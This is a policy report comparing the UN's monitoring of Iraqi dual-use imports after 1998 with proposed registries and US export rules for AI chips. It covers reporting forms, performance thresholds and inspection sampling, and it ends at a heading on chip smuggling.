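Iraq had continued some forbidden missile work after 1991. In late 1995 it admitted to a secret project for a missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, for which it had tested modified anti-aircraft missiles. In January 1997 inspectors obtained proof that Iraqi engineers had simulated a space rocket based on a banned missile in 1992. The tests and design work were strong evidence because they lacked the innocent explanation that a pump or a heat exchanger usually has.

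## What the system missed after the inspectors left

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and no others arrived until 27 November 2002. During those four years, supplier governments kept notifying the joint unit of their companies' sales, but Iraq sent it no notifications. According to UNMOVIC, Iraqi officials kept filling in their forms throughout but did not submit them.

The joint unit could no longer compare exporters' reports with Iraq's. Until 1998, its most useful warning had been an exporter's form with no matching report from Iraq. Now every exporter's form lacked a match, whether the buyer was a hospital or a missile factory, and the unit had nobody in Iraq who could visit the buyer.

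These years give only a rough idea of what suppliers' notifications can reveal on their own, because the 661 Committee was still reviewing contracts paid for with oil-for-food money and Iraq was getting much better at buying things outside that programme.

### More money and less enforcement

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched Iraq for banned weapons and investigated how Iraq had bought its supplies. *Regime Finance and Procurement*, a chapter of the Group's final report, estimated that Iraq had earned more than $11 billion outside UN-approved channels since the early 1990s. Over $7.5 billion of this came from trade agreements, known as protocols, with neighbouring governments. Kickbacks and surcharges tied to the oil-for-food programme added $2 billion, and smuggled oil another $990 million.

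Much of this trade was hardly secret. Iraq earned more than $4.4 billion from its arrangement with Jordan alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*. The Congressional Research Service noted that investigators had questioned why members of the 661 Committee, including the United States, took no action for ten years to stop Iraq's oil sales outside the programme. Governments that tolerated the sales should have expected Iraq to spend the proceeds.

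Saddam Hussein said in January 2000 that the embargo would "corrode by itself". He tried to speed this up by cultivating Russia, France and China, which had vetoes in the Security Council. The Iraq Survey Group found that companies from Russia, North Korea, Poland, India, Belarus, Taiwan and Egypt became important suppliers of military or dual-use goods between 1998 and 2003, and that Yemen became a transshipment point. The group attributed the growth in this trade to high profits, poor export controls and a lack of international condemnation.

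The Group dated the start of Iraq's rearmament drive to 1997, when UNSCOM was still inspecting, and its peak to 2001. It also wrote that the lack of effective monitoring after 1998 emboldened Saddam. Both may be true, but the inspectors' departure cannot explain the whole increase, which began before they left. Iraq would probably have bought more in these years even if they had stayed, because it had more money.

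### State trading firms and front companies

The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry, led the buying and controlled state-owned trading companies with branches abroad. UNMOVIC found that some of these companies owned shares in foreign trading firms or had close ties to private Iraqi traders, the "local market" that inspectors had begun to notice before 1998. A manufacturer could therefore sell to a front company, which looked like an ordinary foreign customer, without knowing that the Iraqi state was the real buyer.

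The Commission set up one of them, ARMOS, with a Russian general in 1998 to handle its growing business with Russian companies. Another, Al-Basha'ir, dealt with North Korea. In March 2002 it told a North Korean company that Iraq would pay for its contracts under the trade agreement with Syria, and captured documents show that North Korean ships were to deliver the goods to Syrian ports. This kept Iraq's name off the payment and the cargo. By mid-2001 Iraq had signed military contracts worth $10 million with North Korean companies, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that North Korea had delivered long-range missiles.

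Even if a government sent the joint unit every form its exporters filled in, the unit would not learn about sales that exporters concealed from that government. Indian authorities discovered in 2001 that a company called NEC Engineering was trading illegally with Iraq, and opened an investigation to stop it. NEC kept selling and looked for better ways to hide its sales. Among other things, it designed and built a plant in Iraq to make ammonium perchlorate, which accounts for more than half the weight of modern solid rocket fuel.

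### Missile engines from Polish scrapyards

The best-documented banned goods Iraq bought in these years were engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile also known as the Volga. Iraq wanted them for the Al Samoud 2, a new missile for hitting ground targets.

The Iraq Survey Group traced many of the engines to Ewex, a front company in Poland that Iraqi intelligence supported. One of its founders was an Iraqi doctoral student. Ewex used scrap dealers and other middlemen to collect engines from yards run by the Polish military's property agency, which was disposing of decommissioned missiles. In a June 2001 contract, Iraq agreed to pay $1,263,360 for 96 engines, or about $13,000 each, but many arrived damaged.

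The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Sought Poland's Scrap for Edge* (2003) traced the shipments through hundreds of pages of Iraqi documents. Ewex, a Polish export firm, shipped crates of engine parts from the port of Gdynia through Antwerp to Syria, and trucks took them on to Iraq. On 28 April 2002 an Iraqi customs office at the Syrian border recorded a shipment from Poland as "192 technical devices". In February 2002 Ewex had asked for more time to deliver, blaming the attacks of 11 September and Iraq's requests for extra parts.

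Poland's government knew of no sale to report to the UN, because the export firm had no permit to sell military goods and had not applied for one. Polish police discovered the trade by chance in February 2003, while investigating the firm's director for tax fraud. His lawyer said the goods were scrap, the same explanation Russian prosecutors had accepted for the missile gyroscopes sold to Iraq in 1995.

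By then the UN already knew about the engines, because Iraq had declared them in December 2002. UNMOVIC concluded in *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003) that the import had broken the arms embargo. Iraq also declared that in some tests the Al Samoud 2 missile had flown more than 150 kilometres, the limit set in 1991. UNMOVIC consulted a panel of international experts, ruled that the missile was banned and ordered Iraq to destroy it. The inspectors had overseen the destruction of 72 missiles by the time they withdrew in March 2003. UNMOVIC (2004) recorded that 25 missiles and 326 engines had still not been destroyed.

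Nobody has established how many engines Iraq bought:

| Who gave the figure | Engines | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 380 | All imports from 1999 to 2002 |
| Los Angeles Times | Up to 380 | Four Polish contracts, January 2001 to August 2002 |
| Iraq Survey Group | About 280 | Engines obtained from Poland |
| Iraq Survey Group, as cited by UNMOVIC | More than 680 | All imports after 1998 |

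If both of the Group's figures are right, about 400 engines came from outside Poland, and Iraq left at least 300 out of its declaration. But the Group acknowledged confusion about the exact number.

Iraq also ordered equipment for making and testing missile guidance systems. The state trading company that had helped import the engines signed a contract with two foreign firms for navigation systems with laser and fibre-optic gyroscopes, satellite positioning equipment, accelerometers and test equipment. UNMOVIC pieced these purchases together after it returned to Iraq, from declarations, interviews, inspections and files recovered from Iraqi computers.

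### What Iraq disclosed in October 2002

In October 2002, a few weeks before inspections resumed, Iraq gave the UN four years of overdue half-yearly declarations about its sites and equipment. The declarations gave combined figures for the imports Iraq should have notified since 1998. Iraq also supplied the notification forms it had prepared but never sent. These were potentially more useful to the joint unit, which could compare them with suppliers' forms sale by sale.

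The backlog included most of the chemical and biological goods that Iraq had bought outside UN channels. These included DNA sequencers, which read genetic code, and corrosion-resistant equipment for chemical plants. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq had used them for permitted purposes and found no evidence that Iraq had planned to make weapons with them.

The Iraq Survey Group was more suspicious. Its *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists deals and attempted deals for goods such as autoclaves, which sterilise laboratory equipment, and a DNA synthesiser that a Jordanian company tried to buy in Germany. But the Group cautioned that it lacked full technical details and did not know whether the UN had approved the sales. UNMOVIC replied that it needed to see the supporting data before it could judge whether any such purchases were connected to chemical or biological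 weapons.

UNMOVIC's evidence suggests that Iraq evaded the rules on chemical and biological equipment mostly to supply ordinary laboratories and factories. This is plausible, since buying outside the UN programme avoided the 661 Committee's long delays. If so, a missing notification was a weaker sign of guilt than the mechanism's "strong presumption" implied.

The backlog of forms is poor evidence that Iraq would have reported its imports without inspections. Iraq kept the forms to itself for almost four years and handed them over only when inspectors were about to return and the United States was threatening to invade. By then, some of the goods had been in use for years.

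### The aluminium tubes

Another purchase was discovered before the goods reached Iraq, and governments argued for two years about what it meant. In early 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation. An account sympathetic to the CIA, reprinted by National Review, adds that the tubes were seized in the Middle East and that the Iraqi agent tried to get them back by claiming they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. Albright (2003), a specialist in nuclear proliferation, wrote that Iraq had sought over 100,000 tubes.

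Iraq's tubes were 81 millimetres across and made of a strong alloy, 7075-T6. That put them above both of the 1051 list's thresholds for tubes that could serve as rotors, the spinning cylinders of a uranium centrifuge. But tubes of that size and strength also suit the body of a small artillery rocket, and the list could not exclude tubes that somebody wanted for another use.

US agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes for centrifuges. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that Iraq planned to do so, and their view prevailed in the National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment of October 2002. The Department of Energy, which had its own centrifuge experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were for rockets.

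Some of the evidence fitted both explanations equally well. Iraq had tried to buy the tubes in secret, for example, but it would have hidden the purchase in either case, because the arms embargo also barred it from importing rocket parts.

The price was no better a guide to the tubes' purpose. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that Iraq had agreed to pay a premium for them, which suggested an important use. But Brookings reports that when the Department of Energy asked an American manufacturer to quote for the same tubes, the quote was higher than the price Iraq had agreed to pay.

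The tubes' design was more informative. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that they were far from the ideal size for a centrifuge, but had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s. Before 1991, Iraq had tested much better centrifuges than it could have made from these tubes, so the CIA's explanation required Iraq to have gone back to an inferior design. The Algemeiner's *The Iraq War's Intelligence Fiasco 14 Years On* reports that Iraq had also asked for an anodised outer surface, a protective coating that centrifuge rotors do not need.

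The CIA thought the tubes could supply 25,000 centrifuges, but these would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts, and nobody had found Iraq trying to get them. A good record of a country's imports helps with this kind of check. A single notification describes one component, but the whole record may show whether the buyer is collecting the rest. The record has to be fairly complete, though, because any parts the buyer smuggles in will be missing from it.

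US officials also pointed to Iraq's interest in magnets, another centrifuge component. The Iraq Survey Group later found that an Iraqi company had signed a contract in about 2000 for a magnet production line from Romania, but had received no equipment or materials under it.

The IAEA could examine all this in Iraq once inspections resumed. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for use in centrifuges, and none so far that it had imported magnets for centrifuges, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the US Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the information available to the agencies before the war had indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

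The Department of Energy had reached the right answer without sending anyone to Iraq, so inspections were not the only way to settle the question. Its analysts knew how centrifuges worked, but Brookings found that they were effectively shut out of the process. A notification office could likewise find a suspicious purchase promptly and still misjudge its purpose if the people assessing it did not listen to those who understood the equipment.

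### UNMOVIC's verdicts

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* called the mechanism "very successful in the monitoring of imported dual-use items". The commission's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) said the mechanism had provided a high degree of confidence that Iraq did not divert such items to banned work. But UNMOVIC conceded in its longer history of Iraq's procurement that the mechanism's effectiveness "was diminished" when there were no inspectors in the country.

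The praise holds only for the goods that Iraq declared, and UNMOVIC was judging a system that it had inherited and helped to run.

After 1998, the joint unit could still add up the sales that governments reported, but it could not check whether, for example, a fermenter had reached the vaccine plant named on the form. "Diminished" seems too mild a word for that loss. None of the accounts of the engines, the guidance equipment or the tubes attributes their discovery to a supplier's notification.

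UNMOVIC also argued that inspections had deterred Iraq, noting that it halted its banned missile projects of 1992–1993 once monitoring was fully under way and resumed such work only after 1998. The defector Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told the inspectors that inspections had deterred Iraq. The timing supports this, but Iraq bought the gyroscopes while UNSCOM was monitoring its missile sites, so inspections did not deter every banned purchase. They may have done more to discourage Iraq from building and testing missiles, which is harder to hide than buying parts.

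The Al Samoud 2 fits that explanation. Iraq displayed launchers for the missile at a military parade in December 2000, when there were no inspectors to measure its range. UNMOVIC inspectors returned two years later, and in less than three months they declared the missile illegal and ordered its destruction.

### Why nobody knows what share came to light

Calculating what share of Iraq's illicit purchases the UN detected requires knowing how many there were. The Iraq Survey Group could not supply that total, even though it had advantages that no inspector had had, including captured documents and former officials in detention.

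Many of its documents recorded offers, negotiations or signed contracts, and the Group warned that these often did not confirm that a deal had gone through. Counting every contract would therefore overstate what Iraq received, but counting only confirmed deliveries would miss goods whose paperwork had disappeared. The Group also did not try to determine which purchases of dual-use goods had broken the sanctions, so its list mixes possible violations with sales that the UN may have known about and approved.

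UNMOVIC compared the Group's findings with its own and found that they largely agreed. The Group had discovered Iraqi and foreign companies that UNMOVIC had not known about. It had also discovered attempts after 1998 to get long-range missiles from abroad, the extent of which UNMOVIC had not known. UNMOVIC knew of missile contracts that the Group had not directly addressed, and suggested that combining the two sets of data might give a fuller picture.

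The overlap between the two sets cannot give a reliable total for purchases, just as it could not for the two sides' notifications. UNMOVIC and the Group had interviewed many of the same people, and both were more likely to find a large missile contract than a small cash deal. Purchases that one missed were therefore likely to be missed by the other, so an estimate based on the overlap would probably be too low.

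Even for the engines alone, the share that Iraq disclosed is uncertain. It declared 380, which was 56 per cent of the total if it imported 680 and all of them if it imported only 380. Either percentage measures what Iraq admitted under the threat of war, and suppliers' notifications are not known to have revealed any of the engines.

The post-war search is better evidence of what Iraq built than of what it bought. The Group found no stocks of banned weapons and no sign that Iraq had restarted its banned programmes, apart from its work on missiles, although it could not rule out small leftover quantities of weapons. So the goods the UN missed between 1999 and 2002 helped Iraq build missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but as far as anyone has found, they did not give it a new chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

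### How the mechanism ended

The mechanism formally remained in place long after it had stopped working. In May 2003, Resolution 1483 lifted most of the sanctions and ended the work of the 661 Committee, and the Goods Review List lapsed as a result. But the Council reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations, so UNMOVIC considered the duty to notify still in force.

On 29 June 2007, the Council adopted Resolution 1762, which immediately ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA under the Iraq resolutions. The joint unit belonged to those two bodies, so no office remained to receive notifications. But Iraq's disarmament obligations stayed in place.

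Resolution 1957 of 15 December 2010 removed the import mechanism's remaining legal basis. It terminated the weapons-related measures in paragraphs 8 to 13 of Resolution 687, on which the mechanism and the monitoring plans rested. The mechanism had ended in practice in 2007 and ended in law no later than 2010, twelve years after Iraq stopped sending its forms.

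## Designing import and export reports for AI chips

Iraq's import reports covered hundreds of kinds of goods, and nobody knew how many of each existed. The trade in AI chips is much narrower. A few companies design them, one company in Taiwan makes most of them, and each chip can have its own serial number. A reporting system could therefore track every chip from the factory through each later holder. The difficulty is the number of chips. By October 1998 UNSCOM had tagged 2,012 pieces of dual-use equipment in Iraq, while one large data centre now holds more than 400,000 AI chips.

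### How a chip reaches its users

Nvidia, the US company that sells most AI chips, designs them but owns no chip factory, so a foundry makes the processors to its designs. The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A packaging company, often TSMC again, joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Server makers such as Foxconn and Dell build the chips into servers or whole racks. They sell to large data-centre owners directly and to many smaller ones through distributors and resellers. The owner may rent out the machines over the internet to cloud customers, who never handle the hardware.

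Renting out chips makes the end user harder to identify. A veterinary institute that imported a fermenter would have been both its owner and its user. At Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor use them too, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Customers can also change without any chip moving. An import form for chips would need separate lines for the owner, the operator and the largest customers.

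Amazon and Google also design chips for their own data centres, so some chips reach their users without being sold. A duty to report every change of location or holder would cover these chips, but a duty to report only sales would not.

The packaging company is best placed to file the first report, because it turns the processor into a usable chip and knows exactly how many chips it has finished. After that, the sender and the recipient could each report every transfer.

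The Iraqi mechanism had no equivalent of the packager's report, so it could not reveal a shipment that neither side reported. With AI chips, once a packager has reported making a chip, someone always has to account for it. If the chip stops appearing in reports, the registry's operator can ask its last known holder where it went.

### Which hardware to list

| Item | Other uses | Who sells it | Report it? |
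|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Scientific computing; the fastest gaming cards have similar processors | A handful of designers | Yes |
| Servers and racks containing AI chips | The same as the chips inside | A dozen or more large makers, and many resellers | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Few | Three companies make nearly all of it | Yes, on delivery to the packager |
| Fast networking equipment | Ordinary cloud services, scientific computing | Several large makers, and many makers of cables and optical parts | No |
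| Power and cooling equipment | Factories, hospitals, offices | Hundreds of companies | No |

A list has to include servers as well as chips, since few buyers order a bare chip. The original US rule of October 2022 covered both advanced chips and computers containing them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on dual-use goods.

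It is harder to decide whether the reports should cover gaming cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary computer processors, and calls for more research on whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Millions of people own gaming cards, so listing them would create the same problem as crop sprayers did in Iraq. A sensible compromise would be to report only bulk orders, since a company that buys 5,000 gaming cards is probably not using them for gaming.

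Reports on high-bandwidth memory have a different use, which is to check the packager's reports. Nvidia's B200 chip uses eight stacks of this memory. Suppose memory makers report delivering 8 million stacks for B200s, and the packager reports finishing 900,000 chips. Those chips would need 7.2 million stacks, so the packager has to account for the other 800,000, enough for 100,000 more chips. Some will be in its warehouse and some will have been spoiled in production. The United States has controlled this memory as a separate item since December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains.

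Power and cooling equipment is too common to list, but it can still help to check what a data centre has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking equipment to operate. Much of the cooling stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, so this check doesn't depend on chiller manufacturers filing reports. In September 2025 Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could support 200 megawatts. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, that is enough for 100,000 chips, so an owner who had declared only 50,000 would need to explain the difference.

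### Performance thresholds and redesign

The main US measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A data-centre chip falls in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density threshold covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine, much as Iraq could have combined ten 49-litre vessels.

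Nvidia has responded to these limits by redesigning its chips. The 2022 rule covered chips that had both fast calculation and fast links to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 but had slower links. In 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition about links and added the one about density. Nvidia then made the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. TPP does not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

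A later US rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, uses both measures. It lets officials consider exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits. The exporter has to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. These requirements are good precautions against chips that are faster than their data sheets state.

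Thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. The limit of 4,800 is just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. One gaming card had passed it by the end of 2022, and the GB200 chips at Colossus 2 have a TPP of about 40,000. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which deals with US competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold". The committee objected to selling China chips even moderately better than those China makes itself, so the threshold would presumably rise as Chinese chips improve.

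A rolling threshold makes more sense for licences than for reports, because old chips remain useful in large numbers. If the system's operator stopped counting H100s when better chips arrived, it could miss 10,000 of them in one building. Chip designers have spent a lot of money developing slower chips to avoid licences, but they would have little reason to do so to avoid a form. The two thresholds can differ, so the reporting threshold could stay low while governments argue about the licensing one.

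A threshold can also apply to a group of chips rather than to one. Here the current US rules and the strictest treaty proposal differ widely:

| Threshold or site | Total TPP | In H100s | In GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control on a single chip | 4,800 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Treaty draft's limit for a group of chips | About 250,000 | 16 | Between 6 and 7 |
| US limit on remote access at a data centre | 12 million | About 760 | About 300 |
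| Colossus 2 | About 17.6 billion | 1.1 million | 440,000 |

### Proposals for a chip registry

Researchers had proposed a registry before most of these rules existed. eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* describes a plan for chip producers, sellers and resellers to report all transfers to an international registry, with regular audits. Each chip could have a unique identifier. The researchers warned that this could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US elections, argued for a registry as a way to enforce existing export controls, but described Congress as unlikely to pass one soon.

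*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the fullest list of what the registry should contain. Manufacturers, including Nvidia and Google, would register every chip above a performance threshold. A central database would record each chip's serial number, successive owners, location and declared use, and every transfer between organisations or across borders. Without routine checks, such a system could become merely symbolic, according to the paper.

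*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds a rule that the last holder on record is responsible if a chip goes missing. This gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Inspectors would audit the records at random, from foundries to data centres, instead of checking every chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry with the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their uranium and plutonium. It rates a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the relevant level of technology in 2023. Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate items, whereas some of the material in an enrichment plant is always stuck in its pipes.

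The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop companies and governments from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely. Countries would have 120 days to inventory their chip clusters and would give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer. Broken chips would still count, so that owners couldn't write off working chips as scrap.

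The threshold is 16 H100s or the equivalent. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on the treaty text, explains that this figure fits the treaty's separate limits on training AI models. It also acknowledges that a country could run a secret project on undeclared chips, and relies on intelligence and special inspections to find them.

Requiring notice of every transfer would create a lot of paperwork for repairs alone. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site like Colossus 2 failed each year, the owner would send away about 60 a day. If each had to wait 14 days before it was sent, about 840 broken chips would be waiting at any time. A weekly notice covering all repairs would be more practical, if the repairer reported the serial number of each chip it received and sent back.

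Some proposals cover how chips are used as well as who has them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which data-centre operators record each large job's size, its project, and whether it trains a model or runs one. According to the paper, an operator could probably fake a record this simple. A record detailed enough for somebody to repeat the training would be harder to fake, but it would contain the company's most valuable secrets.

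### What US rules require in late 2026

US officials already collect some of this information, mostly through licensing. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest change, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

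Buyers in those five countries are exempt from licensing if they or their parent company have their headquarters in the United States and the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), and whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore requires notification rather than permission for shipments to these buyers, but with monthly reporting, officials may learn of a shipment only after it has arrived.

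The same rule covers renting chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau decided in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Now an exporter needs a licence for any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between two connected buildings. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence.

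The rule exempts recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption requires reports, and the computing must serve no other purpose. The second condition will be hard to check from a form, because the same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

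Applications to sell H200-class chips to China require the most detail. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the exporter must state how many units it has shipped to American customers, and the processing power it sells to China may not exceed half of what it sells in the United States. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers, and list any intended cloud customers from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year. The joint unit learned of Iraqi transactions at a similar rate in 1998, although one chip application can cover thousands of items.

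The US procedure most like the Iraqi one is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The 2024 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* applies it to exports of certain advanced chips to China and other embargoed countries, but not to the most powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres. The exporter must notify the Bureau at least 25 days before shipment, using the same online system as for a licence application, and give enough information for officials to decide whether the chip qualifies.

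The Bureau also imposes duties near the start of the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies, which must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from a country subject to a licence requirement.

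Congress may add a duty to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. A draft of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee would require licence holders to report credible information that a chip is somewhere other than its licensed location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

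These rules give US officials the seller's account of a sale, including whatever the buyer told the seller, but no matching report from the importing government. Malaysia could provide part of one, because since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. This requirement is stronger than the Iraqi mechanism's, under which transit countries had to report a shipment only if they learned where it was going. Export rules also don't cover chips that stay in the United States, including those in the country's largest data centres.

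### A site the size of Colossus 2

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power, the power available to its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second in the world in November, behind a site in New Carlisle with 1,037 megawatts.

The number of chips can be estimated from the power each one needs. According to a company filing, one group of 110,000 GB300 processors uses 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts each including their share of the server. Network switches and other equipment add to this. When the site held only its first 110,000 chips, Epoch AI put its IT power at 239 megawatts, or 2.17 kilowatts a chip. Dividing 946 megawatts by 2.17 kilowatts gives about 436,000 chips.

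The filing supports this figure, describing groups of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 processors, or at least 440,000 in all. Epoch AI used the filing in making its power estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent match would be, but its estimates of the site's cooling and electricity supply also fit the figure.

Nvidia sells these chips mainly in racks of 72, so 440,000 chips would fill about 6,100 racks. Suppose an American cloud company builds a site of this size in Malaysia, and a server maker in Taiwan sends the racks in shipments of 100. The two reports for one shipment might look like this:

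| Line on the form | Exporter's entry | Importer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 2027-00418 | 2027-00418 |
| Goods | 100 GB200 racks | 100 GB200 racks |
| AI chips | 7,200 | 7,200, of which 3 damaged |
| Total TPP | 288 million | 288 million |
| Serial numbers | File listing 7,200 chips by rack | File listing 7,200 chips by rack and position in the building |
| Previous holder | Packaging company in Taiwan | Server maker in Taiwan |
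| Owner and operator | US cloud company; its Malaysian subsidiary | US cloud company; its Malaysian subsidiary |
| Date | Leaves Taiwan 1 March 2027 | Arrives 4 March; switched on 20 March |
| Customers using more than 12 million TPP | Not known | Two, named in an annex |

The buyer would file an advance notice to get the transaction number, as Iraq was supposed to, and complete its entry after delivery. The form should also define "chip". Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two AI chips and an ordinary processor, so an importer who counted modules would report 3,600 when the exporter had reported 7,200 chips. Half the shipment would seem to be missing even though both reports were true, as with the chemical mixture that one country declared as a whole and the other by its ingredients.

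At 100 racks a shipment, the whole data centre would need 61 pairs of reports, about as much correspondence as half a year of Iraq's notified trade produced in 1998. Shipments of ten racks would produce ten times as much. Even that is manageable, because a computer can compare two lists of 7,200 serial numbers in less than a second. The joint unit had a harder task, because it had to work out whether a "fermenter" in one report and a "bioreactor" in another were the same machine.

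Smaller buyers could create more work than the giant sites. A university that buys one server with eight H100s needs the same two forms as a company that buys 100 racks. Leaving out small sales would save effort, but a buyer could then order one server from each of fifty resellers without any of the sales being reported. It would be better to keep the forms short and have the operator add up each owner's chips. The joint unit could add up growth media this way, but the 1051 list's thresholds for vessels did not apply to a buyer's total.

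### Counting the chips on site

Physical checks would be the harder part. In October 1998 UNSCOM had one monitoring inspector for every 63 tagged items, a ratio that would mean about 7,000 inspectors for Colossus 2. The site would need fewer than that, because its chips sit in identical racks at one address, while UNSCOM's inspectors had much else to watch and travelled between sites all over Iraq. Software can also read the serial number of a running chip, though an inspector would need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the result.

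Random checks could reduce the work, but how much depends on how small a loss the system has to catch. Suppose inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the 440,000 on record and ask to see those chips:

- **4,400 chips missing, or 1 per cent:** checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.
- **300 missing, about the US limit for remote access:** inspectors would have to check about 4,400 for the same chance.
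- **7 missing, just above the treaty draft's limit:** they would have to check about 153,000, more than a third of the site.

Random audits therefore suit a government worried about large diversions, but they could not enforce the treaty draft's threshold at a site this large. To enforce it, inspectors would need either seals on the racks or an automatic count of every chip.

This assumes that the chips are already in the registry. Registering new chips at the packager would be fairly easy, but companies have already sold millions, some through several resellers. The owners of those chips would have to declare them, and UNSCOM's experience with Iraq's inventories suggests that the first declarations would contain many errors and some lies.

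Concentrated production helps only if the foundry knows who its customers are. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. A registry would have recorded those chips correctly but listed the front companies as the buyers.

China also has data centres that run on Huawei's own chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) cut its estimate for one Huawei site from 118,000 Ascend 910C chips to 104,700, and added 7,700 of an older model. Outsiders can evidently estimate the number of chips at such a site from its buildings and power supply, but not to within a few thousand. The registry would need reports from Huawei and its manufacturers to get an exact count, and that would require the Chinese government's cooperation.

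## Detecting AI chips that are diverted or used from abroad

A registry entry that names a front company becomes false as soon as the company ships its chips to China. Smugglers have used front companies to get around US export controls since 2022, just as Iraq used them to buy missile engines. The best estimates of the number of smuggled chips are in the hundreds of thousands.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

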